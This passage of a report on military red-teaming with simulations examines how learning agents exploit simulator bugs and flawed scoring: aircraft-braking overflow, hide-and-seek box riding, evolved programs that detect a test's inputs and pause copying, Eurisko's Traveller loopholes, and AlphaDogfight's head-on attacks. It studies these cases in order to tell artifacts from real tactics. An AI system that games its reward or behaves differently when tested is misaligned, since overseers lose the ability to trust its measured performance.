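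In a 1997 case closer to military engineering, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The search produced nearly perfect results almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which was suspicious for such a hard problem. The software was creating a force too large for the computer to store, so the number overflowed to zero and the simulator recorded a landing with no stress on the aircraft or pilot.

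Another search, for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, put all the atoms at the same point, much like the hypothetical swarm that packs fifty drones into one cubic meter. The physicists corrected their model, but the next search's result violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek. Hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games, seekers were using the locked ramps to climb onto boxes and ride them to the shelters. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground, and a box moved with any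 agent standing on it and gripping it. A real person could not move a box this way, because they would have nothing outside the box to push against.

The hiders responded by locking every box before they built a shelter. Teams of one or two often ran out of time, and the hiders' reward kept falling. Hiders also exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, according to the technology site Packt Hub, and seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

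### Errors in sensing and timing

A simulator can reveal information that would not be available outside it. In one experiment from the 2018 collection, researchers evolved neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing its last answer. The researchers discovered this by examining the networks and fixed it by shuffling the objects. A red force could similarly memorize the order in which a simulated radar searches the sky. It could also rely on the exact position of every aircraft, which the programs in the AlphaDogfight Trials were given.

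Charles Ofria had a related problem with self-copying programs. A separate test was supposed to remove any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, but the programs evolved to detect the test's fixed inputs and stop copying. When Ofria randomized the inputs, some programs used their speed-up only part of the time and passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates through each program's ancestry.

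Timing errors often come from shortcuts that save computation. One simulator of soft robots used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolutionary search favored tiny bodies, whose lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The corrective force that then pushed the cells out made the robots vibrate quickly across the ground. To stop this, the researchers set a larger minimum body size, changed how the simulator chose its time steps, and added damping at the ground.

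### Scoring and missing costs

A score can reward the wrong thing even when the physics is correct. In a project that evolved jumping creatures, the score was the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some creatures scored nearly ten times as high as expected. The experimenter watched them and saw tall poles with heavy tops, which fell over and swung their feet into the air. In hide-and-seek, some hiders shielded themselves with boxes and left the arena, so the researchers subtracted 10 points from any agent that went too far outside.

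Missing costs mattered most with Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for the space wargame Traveller. Each tournament player spent a trillion imaginary credits on ships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat reports in *Nature of Heuristics III* that Eurisko's fleets won the national tournaments of 1981 and 1982.

Eurisko developed its 1981 fleet through about 10,000 simulated battles, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). Most entrants brought about 20 lightly armored ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In the first match, it lost 50 ships and sank 19 of the opponent's 20. Lenat guided the search, removed mistakes, and claimed about 60% of the credit for the win.

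Several gaps in the rules helped:

- Missiles cost and weighed nothing, and their launchers reloaded forever. This comes from Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of proposed changes.
- Some small, agile ships were almost impossible to hit. Eurisko's fleet included one after a lifeboat survived round after round in a simulated battle.
- Part of each fleet had to stay back as fuel tankers. Eurisko's tankers were warships, which could instantly trade places with damaged ships at the front.

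These designs were legal, so Eurisko won fairly. The idea that many cheap, tough ships can beat a few expensive ones may also apply to real forces. But a navy could not count on weightless missiles or on crews willing to lose half the fleet. The naval red-teaming searches were unrealistic in a similar way, since they could make red's boats faster without any penalty.

For 1982, the organizers made trading places take longer and banned a fighter that could reach the battle without a carrier. Housman's draft also proposed limiting each turret to 30 missiles and making a roll of 12 always hit a fighter. Lenat writes that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one new loophole, a fleet sank its own damaged ship so that it would not slow the other ships. Lenat told Johnson that after Eurisko's second win, the organizers said they would end the tournaments if it entered and won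 again.

Human players looked for loopholes too. Housman complains that designers grouped their weapons to exploit a damage rule and tried to use robots to get around the limit on pilots. An exploit that a machine finds might therefore also occur to a person, but a real enemy could use it only if the rule also held in war.

### How common these exploits are

These cases don't show how often exploits occur, and amusing failures probably get more attention than they deserve. The 2018 collection draws on the work of more than 50 researchers, but its editors chose the stories because they were surprising, and nobody counted the ordinary runs. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* says that agents "quite often" exploit their environment, but gives no rate.

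Subtle exploits may get too little attention. A simulated creature that shoots into the air is easy to notice, but a red force that benefits when the simulator understates radar range by 10% looks competent. Even visible errors can last for years. An evolved player of the arcade game Q*bert found a scoring bug that the game's original developers had not known about. Testers could estimate how often wins depend on errors in their own simulator by checking a random sample of red's winning plans, and they could publish the result.

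### Telling an artifact from a tactic

The strangeness of an opponent's behavior is a poor guide to whether it is exploiting the simulator. In one simulation, researchers searched for ways a six-legged robot could walk with its feet on the ground for different shares of the time. They assumed it could not walk without its feet touching the ground, but it flipped over and walked on its elbows. In a student tournament for a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, an evolved player won by choosing squares extremely far away. Opposing programs enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. The move had no strategic value, but it exposed a real flaw in those programs. An enemy might crash an air defense system in a similar way with absurd radar tracks.

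A second simulator built by another team will probably not have the same collision bug, so an attack that relies on the bug should fail there. But the attack may also fail because the second simulator is wrong, so testers should find where the two simulated battles first diverge.

Noise and delay disrupt exploits that need exact timing or positions, but they can also disrupt a real tactic that red learned under perfect conditions. Testers should therefore retrain red with the noise and delay before dismissing an attack as an exploit.

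Varying the physics exposes an exploit only if testers vary the part that is wrong. Baker and colleagues randomized the walls, boxes and starting positions, and box riding still appeared. In a comparison of seven setups, it appeared in all three that had random walls and in none of the four without walls. To expose it, testers would have to stop agents from pushing themselves along while off the ground.

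Specialists can spot flaws that a score doesn't measure. In one anecdote, a search for underground rock layers produced excellent scores, but an expert saw at once that the layers were geologically absurd. Specialists may also reject a real tactic because it is unfamiliar, so testers should ask them which step could not happen and why.

**Hardware** is the strongest check on physics, but a trial covers only the conditions in which it takes place.

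To see how the checks work together, suppose that red can steer the drones in Palmas's simulator, and that its best attack raises average damage from 41% to 70%. The recordings show each drone switching between 10 meters per second to the left and 10 to the right at every time step, so the weapons keep aiming at the wrong side. That is a change of 20 meters per second in a tenth of a second, or about 20 times the acceleration of gravity. The drone's engineers say that it can manage about a tenth of that. The testers then get these invented results:

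| Check | Average damage |
|---|---|
| Same attack in new battles | 69% |
| Same attack, with sideways acceleration limited to 20 m/s² | 43% |
| Red retrained under that limit | 55% |
| Retrained again with noisy, delayed observations | 54% |
| That attack replayed in a second simulator | 52% |

The first attack is a simulator artifact, because nearly all of its advantage disappears under a realistic limit. But retraining the drones reveals a real weakness. They now weave more slowly, taking a full second to reverse direction, and still do much more damage than before. The testers then fly one real drone past one real weapon without firing. The weapon's aim is off by 20 centimeters when the drone flies straight and by more than a meter when it weaves. The testers should correct both the simulated drone and blue's aiming software, which assumes straight flight.

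### Pursuit drones in simulation and in flight

Some learned tactics do work on real hardware. *AgilePE* trained a pursuer and an evader in simulation, then flew the policies on real quadrotors without further training. The simulator delayed thrust by 45 milliseconds and rotation by 30, and varied those delays at random. It also added errors of up to 10% in thrust and 30% in turning rate.

The evader used two evasive maneuvers in flight. In one, it dashed to the side of the arena, reversed and slipped behind the pursuer before the pursuer could turn. In simulation, the evader had also exploited a scripted pursuer's slow turning to stay behind it. In the other maneuver, the evader swung rapidly left and right to escape the pursuer's field of view. The use of both maneuvers in flight is good evidence that they are physically possible and do not depend on a simulator bug.

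The flights are weaker evidence about a real chase. The paper gives no success rates for them, and an external motion-capture system measured the drones' positions 120 times a second. Drones that had to find each other with their own cameras might lose track of each other sooner. The flights also took place in a confined arena, and the first maneuver began with a dash to the arena's edge.

Gavin and Bronz have tested their net-carrying interceptors only in simulation, where three pursuers caught the strongest evader in 88% of episodes. The penalty that keeps the evader away from the walls confines it to a central zone of about 5% of the arena's volume. As in Traveller, the rule that closed one loophole created a new one, and the pursuers learned to drive the evader toward the edge of that zone because they could expect it to turn back.

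The rewards also leave out a tactic that a real intruder might well try, which is luring an interceptor into the ground. Neither side gains anything when the other crashes, which keeps the agents focused on the chase. Removing the central zone, rewarding the evader for causing crashes, and retraining it against the same pursuers could show how much of the 88% depends on these choices.

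## Air combat from the AlphaDogfight Trials to live flight

Flying fighter jets is a harder test of whether learned tactics work outside the simulator than flying small quadrotors in an arena. In 2019, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in which software agents fought simulated dogfights (close-range battles between fighters). By 2023, agents from the follow-on program were flying a real F-16 against a human pilot in another F-16.

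### Eight teams and a ladder of opponents

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest from the point of view of APL, which built the simulator and the red force. DARPA chose eight teams, including a university research institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin. Each had less than a year to develop an agent that could fly an F-16 and defeat another F-16. JSBSim, an open-source flight model, calculated how the aircraft responded to the controls.

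APL's red agents ranged from a moving target to a skilled opponent:

| Agent | Behavior | What it represented |
|---|---|---|
| Zombie | Flies straight and level at a fixed speed | Cruise missile |
| Rosie | Makes small, timed changes in altitude and speed | Aircraft in a simple turning fight |
| BUD FSM | Recognizes the state of the fight and picks a scripted response | Novice pilot |
| AlphaMav0 | Follows a policy learned through self-play, without human input | Expert pilot |

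A scripted agent with an enemy closing in from behind could, for example, slow down sharply so that the enemy overshot.

APL trained its best agents with software called Coliseum, which keeps frozen copies of earlier agents for the newest one to fight. When the newest agent wins often enough, Coliseum adds a copy of it and makes the training task more like the full dogfight. It usually picks opponents by Elo rating, so strong agents come up more often than weak ones. Like the entry rule for Li and colleagues' pool, this tends to leave out opponents that beat one agent but lose to most others. AlphaStar's league instead favored opponents that were hard for a particular agent to beat.

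The teams received APL's agents before the first event and could train against them, so beating those agents showed little about how a team's agent would handle an unfamiliar opponent. Fights between the teams' agents were a better test. In the final, on August 20, 2020, Falco, an agent from the small company Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin's agent 16–4. Falco then beat an Air Force F-16 instructor pilot with the call sign Banger 5–0.

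Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, according to its developers' paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023). Five wins in five fights is statistically compatible with a true win rate as low as 55%.

### How the scoring favored head-on attacks

The simulated aircraft did not fire shells. An F-16 did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide, extending 1 degree to each side of the nose. Pope and colleagues give the rate for an opponent d feet away:

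damage per second = (3000 − d) ÷ 2500

The damage rate rises from zero at 3,000 feet to one unit per second at 500 feet, and is zero at any closer distance. A shot from the front does as much damage as a shot from behind at the same distance.

Suppose that two F-16s fly straight at each other at about 480 miles per hour each, which closes the gap at 1,400 feet per second. If one aims perfectly from 3,000 feet until it breaks off at distance D, it does this much damage:

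total damage = ∫ (3000 − d) ÷ (2500 × 1400) dd, from D to 3000 = (3000 − D)² ÷ 7,000,000

| Breaks off at | Time on target | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet | 0.7 seconds | 0.14 |
| 1,000 feet | 1.4 seconds | 0.57 |
| 800 feet | 1.6 seconds | 0.69 |
| 500 feet | 1.8 seconds | 0.89 |

Pope and colleagues do not state how much health each aircraft had. If it was one unit, a perfect pass at this speed would leave the opponent with 11% of its health, and a pass at 1,250 feet per second or slower would destroy it. That would fit the quick kills DeMay and colleagues report. Fighter pilots normally try to get behind an opponent, which can take several turns. From 2,000 feet behind, an F-16 in this simulator would then need two and a half seconds of perfect aim to do one unit of damage.

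Falco took the faster route, turning straight toward its opponent and veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organization. This required very precise flying. A 1-degree error equals about 52 feet at the far end of the cone but only 9 feet at the near end, where the damage rate is highest.

During a head-on pass, the two aircraft can damage each other. Pope and colleagues report that Falco often had little health left when it beat their agent, but the contest counted these as full wins. In a real fight, such an exchange could easily destroy both aircraft, and a damaged F-16 would not keep flying perfectly until its health reached zero.

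### Perfect information and no danger

The agents received the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, without sensor noise. DeMay and colleagues list this perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features. The human pilot wore a virtual-reality headset that showed an icon pointing to the opponent whenever it was out of view, and flashed red when the opponent was scoring hits. But the pilot still had to find and follow the opponent by eye.

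The simulation favored the pilot in one respect, because the pilot did not have to endure the strong forces of tight turns. It also removed the danger of real combat, where a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. Pope and colleagues do not include collision among the ways for a fight to end. They list only running out of time and losing all health, either to gunfire or by flying below 1,000 feet.

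Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of one another. They also forbid gun attacks from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, which rules out head-on shots. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the program, said in *DARPA*, Aviation Week's report on the final, that both aircraft broke these limits "routinely". Banger said that following the rules builds habits, and that the agent could exploit a pilot's reluctance to fly so close. Combat has no such rules, so this could be a real weakness in pilot training, even though the simulated gun was unrealistic.

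Banger could adapt between fights, but Falco's policy was fixed. In the fifth fight, Banger maneuvered hard to survive the first passes and took the fight down toward the minimum altitude. In earlier trials, Heron's agents had flown too low in almost half of their defensive situations, but Heron had since trained Falco to avoid this, and Falco won again. With only five fights, Banger had little time to find another flaw. According to a headline in Overt Defense, a gamer later scored a kill on Falco.

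### Why Lockheed Martin's agent lost

Heron trained Falco against 102 other agents with different rewards, controls and network designs. Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, combined three policies, and a fourth network chose among them ten times per second:

- **Control zone** tried to get behind the opponent and stay there. It earned rewards for good position, for closing in from behind and for hits. It lost reward for being hit, flying too low or getting so close that it might overshoot.
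- **Aggressive shooter** attacked from any direction and earned more for close hits. It lost reward for pointing away from the opponent, being hit or flying too low.
- **Conservative shooter** used the same terms, but its reward for hits varied less with distance.

PHANG-MAN trained against itself and 30 other opponents, including scripted agents, its own earlier versions and imitations of other teams' agents. The final version won 191 and lost 57 of 300 test fights against three opponents that its developers chose because they resembled rival agents. It then lost 16 of its 20 fights against Falco. The starting positions differed from those in the test fights, but the result still shows how poorly a team's own test opponents can predict performance against an outsider.

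Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, attributed Falco's success to its steadier aim. Falco adjusted its controls about ten times per second, while many rivals seemed to adjust theirs 50 times. But Pope and colleagues found that PHANG-MAN scored 7% more hits than Falco, though from farther away, so each hit did less damage on average. PHANG-MAN seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass. By the calculation above, breaking off at that distance gives up 0.20 of the possible 0.89 units.

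Pope and colleagues suspect their training method caused this. They had given both aircraft ten times the normal health so that the shooter policies would get more training at gun range, which may have trained PHANG-MAN for longer fights. PHANG-MAN also could not observe its opponent's health, so it could not detect when one more hit would win.

Their reward formula suggests another cause. The reward for a hit fell to half strength at 1,000 feet and about 2% at 800 feet, while the penalty for being hit stayed near full strength. In the contest, a hit at 800 feet did 0.88 units of damage per second. PHANG-MAN's training reward therefore differed from the contest's scoring at close range and favored turning away over shooting. DeMay and colleagues warn that extra rewards of this kind can encourage unintended behavior.

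Tiny calculation errors could also decide a fight. When the developers ran the same network on a different type of graphics processor, its outputs changed by about one part in a million. At 50 decisions per second, the flight paths drifted apart, and some fights had a different winner. Pope and colleagues suspect that differences in rounding were the cause. They retrained the policies with inputs cut to six decimal places and control commands cut to two, so that the agent would behave the same on both types of processor. Because a single win by red may depend on a rounding error, testers should repeat the fight from slightly different starting positions.

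### A real F-16

DARPA's follow-on program, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), moved the agents into the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that experimental software can fly. The agents first flew it in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The program had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when an AI-controlled F-16 first fought a crewed one.

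Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during those flights, as Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. They tested defensive maneuvers first, then nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights. James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, told The Debrief that the agents broke no training rules.

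The agents that won in 2020 had not trained under those rules. The safety distance alone would have made Falco's usual attack much less effective. Under the contest's damage formula, an aircraft that closes at 1,400 feet per second and breaks off at 2,000 feet would do 0.14 units of damage, 84% less than Falco could do by continuing to 500 feet.

Flying also showed that a habit learned in the simulator could work badly in the air. In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI reports that pilots found its agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot and suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Engineers added this limit to training, and the agent was safer and more precise on later flights.

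The flights provide little public evidence about whether the software or a human pilot would win. Officials withheld the results of the 2023 dogfights for national security reasons, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while three versions of the software fought an F-16 pilot with 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience. Kendall called it "roughly an even fight", as DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* reports. That was one passenger's judgment of ten or twelve engagements, and even if the software had won six of twelve, its true win rate could have been from about 21% to 79%.

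Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, reports that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots, but gives no scores. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, told Copp that until an agent actually flies, "it's all guesswork."

As in the simulator, the X-62A's agents did not have to find the opponent with sensors. The other aircraft sent them its position and movements as data, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot. A real enemy would not transmit its position, so the flights tested the agents against real aerodynamics and control delays, but not against missing or misleading information about the enemy.

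### From dogfights to sensors

In April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to guide the X-62A toward a T-38 jet, completing 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Using sensor data is a substantial step beyond receiving the opponent's coordinates, but reaching an intercept position is easier than winning a fight. The announced results also do not show how the agent would perform if the target tried to deceive the agent's sensor.

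A second test program that month tried stronger safety rules and a third-party developer's agent. An upgrade announced in December 2025 will give the X-62A a new radar and more computing power. The Air Force has received more than 30 proposals for test flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, though its organizers had planned to choose only three research scenarios, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026). Flight time is scarce, so most of the search for new tactics will still have to happen in simulation.

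Better safety software could allow more aggressive agents to fly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests in September 2024 of a program that kept the X-62A within set limits even when a human pilot tried to break them. The program passed all 14 tests. Such a program could let a red agent fly more freely, but the limits would also block some of the tactics the agent would use in war.

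In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that AI agents were also flying F-16s from a program called VENOM. A pilot can switch these aircraft between human and AI control. Another program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, will use them to study combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. Combat at that distance depends heavily on missiles and sensors, so Falco's skill at close-range aiming may matter much less. Valpiani, by then a DARPA program manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how such agents will perform in war.

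### Real tactics or a product of the simulator

Colonel Javorsek concluded from the 2020 contest that pilots without AI assistance would lose to opponents who had it, and he called this "not debatable" in a 2021 presentation, *Air Combat Simulation and Training*. Justin Mock, a DARPA commentator at the final, said more cautiously that the AI worked "in this specific scenario", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*. Mock's narrower claim fits the evidence better because the contest had no missiles, radar, wingmen or fuel concerns.

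The Air Force already knew of the head-on attack and had a rule against it in training. The contest added evidence of how well the attack works for a pilot with extremely precise aim and no fear of a collision. Such precise flying is probably achievable in a real aircraft, because later agents flew an F-16 through difficult maneuvers. Passing within 100 feet is also physically possible, and an enemy might accept that risk with an uncrewed aircraft.

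The size of the reward for doing so is much less believable. Like the gun in Selmonaj and colleagues' simulator, the cone did damage instantly, while a real shell takes most of a second to fly 3,000 feet. Engineers could test how much of Falco's success was a simulator artifact by retraining it in a simulator that includes shell flight time, sensor errors and collisions, and that counts a fight that destroys both aircraft as a loss for both.

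Banger still saw a use for the tactic after losing to it. The pilot said that in a fight against a single enemy, "I would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot". An autonomous wingman could take the head-on shot while the human pilot stayed farther away. If an enemy could do the same, testers would want a red force that attacks head-on, even though training rules forbid human pilots to practice such attacks.

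## Machine players in military wargames, including Gamebreaker and SCEPTER

The AlphaDogfight agents each flew one aircraft, knew exactly where the enemy was, and got their score from a formula. In many military wargames, each side may command dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft for days or weeks. A machine player for such a game searches for a course of action, which is a plan for what each unit will do and when. DARPA has funded two programs in this area, Gamebreaker and SCEPTER, but its public pages give no results for either. Most of the available evidence comes from smaller projects. A tournament between people and a machine player, scheduled to start in December 2026, may add more.

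### From one aircraft to a campaign

If 20 units can each receive one of ten orders, a commander has 10²⁰ possible sets of orders for a single turn. Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame 'strategic chaos' with AI* reports that Aaron Kofford, SCEPTER's program manager, says chess suits computers because it is "well-bounded". Real units, by contrast, aren't limited to a fixed list of orders, and a force that has just left its base could do almost anything next.

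Long campaigns also delay feedback. Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, explains that a reinforcement learning agent has to act well in unfamiliar situations, try enough different actions, and work out which action earned a reward, all at the same time. The last task gets much harder in a long game. A convoy may sink on day nine because its escorts used up their missiles on day two. Learning agents usually give less weight to later rewards. With a discount of 1% per decision, a common setting, a victory 1,000 decisions away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, of its full value.

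Many military simulators are slow, and their designers did not expect software to play them. In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks and colleagues (2021) had to add an interface to OpSim, a simulator that connects to the US Army's command software, before a learning agent could command units in it. The interface let outside software read the state of the battle, give orders and choose how much time to simulate before the next decision.

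People may also disagree about who won. In many wargames, umpires decide the result of each clash, a job called adjudication. The US Naval War College's Global 21 had more than 700 participants and ran for nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk's *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* describes simulation as central to its adjudication. A learning agent needs thousands of games, so it can train only where software adjudicates every clash, and it will learn to win under that software's assumptions.

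### What abstraction saves and what it loses

Suppose that a search needs 100,000 simulated battles, as many as the 2004 test of automated red teaming used, and that each is now a ten-day campaign. Running them one after another would take this long:

| Simulator speed | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Real time | 2,700 years |
| 50 times real time | 55 years |
| 10,000 times | 100 days |
| 100,000 times | 10 days |

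DARPA's *SCEPTER* gives the last two speeds as the limits of the program's range, in scenarios with up to 10,000 agents. Such speeds require abstraction, which means replacing a detailed model with a simpler one that keeps only what seems to matter.

One method splits the force into groups and plans each one separately. With the 20 units in four groups of five, each group has 10⁵ possible sets of orders, so the search covers 400,000 sets instead of 10²⁰. But it can no longer find plans in which one group helps another. In the DSO study of a frigate guarding a troop ship, boats from the north lured the frigate away so that boats from the south could reach the troop ship. A search that scored the groups separately would count only losses for the northern boats and discard the plan.

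Another method replaces complicated relationships with straight lines. For example, a red force with 24 missiles might face three sites that can each shoot down 12. If red sends eight missiles to each site, none gets through, but if it sends all 24 to one site, 12 do. A straight-line model based on the second attack might assume that half of all missiles get through, and would predict 12 hits for either attack. The search would then rate the two attacks equally and might select the first, in which every missile is shot down.

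### Gamebreaker

DARPA started Gamebreaker in May 2020 under Dan Javorsek, who also managed the AlphaDogfight Trials. In the program, a game is considered balanced if two equally skilled players each win about half the time. Game companies want balance because lopsided games are less fun, but DARPA wanted to find whatever upsets it because military strategists look for every advantage.

DARPA's *Gamebreaker*, the call for proposals, set out roughly this procedure:

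1. Software agents of controlled skill play the game many times.
2. Researchers use the recorded games to derive a "state equation" that predicts each side's chance of winning from its equipment and tactics.
3. They use the equation to find the smallest change that would make the game lopsided, such as a new weapon, tactic or rule.
4. They predict the effects of changes that the government has chosen, which guards against trivial or absurd solutions.
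5. They repeat the work in a second game to see whether the method transfers.

A simple state equation for blue's chance of winning, p, might be

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 0.1m + 0.1s + 0.5ms

where m is 1 if blue has a longer-range missile, and s is 1 if it has a scout drone. With neither, p is 50%. Either one alone raises it to about 52%, but both together raise it to 67%, because the drone can find targets that only the new missile can reach. Researchers who tested each item alone would miss most of the effect.

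The equation also depends on which agents played the games. If the agents never learn to combine the drone with the missile, the recorded games will look balanced when they are not. DARPA notes in its call that more creative agents explore more of the possible strategies.

Each team could receive at most $1 million for two phases of nine months. DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020) lists nine teams:

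| Team | Games |
|---|---|
| Aurora Flight Sciences, MIT | StarCraft II, Google Research Football |
| BAE, UC Santa Barbara, AIMdyn | StarCraft II, the Air Force Research Laboratory's Stratagem |
| Blue Wave AI Labs | SpringRTS: 1944, OpenRA |
| EpiSci | miniRTS, StarCraft II |
| Heron Systems | DeepRTS, StarCraft II |
| Lockheed Martin, Cycorp | Multi-agent Particle Environment, SpringRTS: 1944 |
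| Northrop Grumman, Hazard Software, Matrix Games | Command: Modern Operations, TORCS |
| Purdue University | microRTS, StarCraft II |
| Radiance Technologies, BreakAway Games | FreeCiv, Zero-K |

Northrop Grumman chose Command, which was the closest of the games chosen to a real campaign. Command simulates air and naval warfare with units based on real equipment, and it shows a submarine only where a sensor last detected it. Users can replace its public data with more accurate figures, such as undisclosed missile speeds, according to Breaking Defense's *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair*. Northrop Grumman planned to test its AI only against other AI players at first.

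When a game company finds an unbeatable tactic, it usually assumes that the game has a design mistake and fixes it. Gamebreaker's researchers looked for such tactics in Command as possible military advantages, but a tactic they found could be either a real opportunity or the result of a wrong number in the database. Researchers could check by varying the missile speeds and sensor ranges within their likely error and seeing whether the advantage survives.

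DARPA lists the program as complete, but the program's page reports no results, so outsiders can't tell whether any team's equation predicted the government's changes or worked in a second game.

### SCEPTER

SCEPTER (Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency) began in 2022. It searches for complete plans, whereas Gamebreaker looked for what makes a contest lopsided. SCEPTER's agents search for courses of action in fast, abstract models, and then human reviewers and trusted, detailed military simulators check a few of the best.

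Breaking Defense describes how the three contractors approached abstraction:

- **Charles River Analytics** combines machine learning with rules of thumb from human experts, much as a driver considers turning left or right but not every angle in between.
- **Parallax Advanced Research** asks experts to draw flowcharts of what could happen and what could follow. The program runs through these repeatedly to learn which paths lead to good results. A retired Air Force master sergeant drew one with almost a thousand events.
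- **BAE Systems** runs existing military simulators and trains a simpler model to reproduce their results. Experts then have to judge whether the details it leaves out are trivial.

Each approach limits surprise in a different way. Parallax's program can find a path that the flowchart's author never considered, but it can't use an event the author left out. BAE's simpler model may be badly wrong about unusual plans if its training data come mostly from conventional ones.

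Checking the fast model's highest-scoring plans in a detailed simulator should catch many that succeed only because of the fast model's errors. It won't recover good plans that the fast model scored badly, because those plans never reach the detailed simulator. Researchers could estimate how many good plans they lose this way by also running a random sample of the rejected plans in the detailed simulator.

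BAE won $8.3 million for the first phase of SCEPTER in September 2022 and later $12 million for the second, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop computer-aided battle planning to find opportunities and weaknesses*. DARPA planned to spend $39 million over three years. Part of the work is finding vulnerabilities in plans written by people, which makes SCEPTER a kind of red force for human planners.

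During the first phase, Kofford told Breaking Defense, "We're still in the 'can this possibly work?' step." Kofford also said that military planners would judge whether the outputs were useful. DARPA's page does not include their verdict or any examples of machine-made plans. The most informative figures would be the share of plans that the detailed simulators confirmed and how many of those the planners had not already considered.

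The U.S. Air Force's newer wargaming system, WarMatrix, also uses game theory and reinforcement learning to generate courses of action. The Air Force's *WarMatrix* slides report that more than 150 users cut the time needed to develop wargames and operational plans by 70% to 80%. These figures are evidence of faster staff work, but not of a stronger opponent. A "User vs AI" mode is still on the development roadmap.

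### Agents with published results

CHALICE, a method for training agents to play the Air Force Research Laboratory's turn-based wargame Stratagem, is one of the more encouraging cases. It relies little on recorded human games, and training takes hours to days on modest computers. Its agents improved over four government-led competitions and became competitive against people and other programs. Stratagem is an abstract game, so CHALICE's modest computing needs support the idea that abstraction makes learning practical. Competitive results alone don't show whether the agents used tactics that experienced players would find new.

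Command is harder to learn because it runs more slowly and allows many more orders. Dimitriu and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Military Simulations in Command*, built a "parameterized" agent for it. Such an agent typically chooses a kind of order and then fills in the details. With 50 units, ten kinds of order and 40 targets, choosing everything at once means comparing 20,000 options. Choosing the unit, order and target separately means comparing only 100 options in total, though the agent has to learn which choices go well together. Delays in a realistic simulator can still make training impractically long.

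Even a very limited search by red can change how good a blue plan looks. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, 2026) tested blue plans in 50 artificial scenarios. When red sampled eight plans and used the best response, blue's wins fell from 46 (92%) to 41 (82%). The benchmark scores plans with synthetic measures of quality and advantage, so the result does not show that red's plans would work in combat.

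The most detailed recent results are discouraging. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes an Army prototype meant to help a small-unit leader plan an attack. The agent commands a squad of about ten soldiers that must destroy an enemy squad in a simulated copy of a training village at Fort Irwin, California. Both sides have only small arms. The agent observes its own position and the enemy's expected position. It trains at 50 times real speed on a computer that costs $4,000 to $5,000. Corbett limited training to six hours because small units often have only hours to plan.

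All five versions finished in time, but none fought well enough to count as successful:

| Version | Hours of training | Average reward | Enemy kills per run | Friendly losses per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.8 | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 2.6 | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller learning steps | 3.5 | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter horizon | 3.5 | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No reward for single casualties | 3.5 | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

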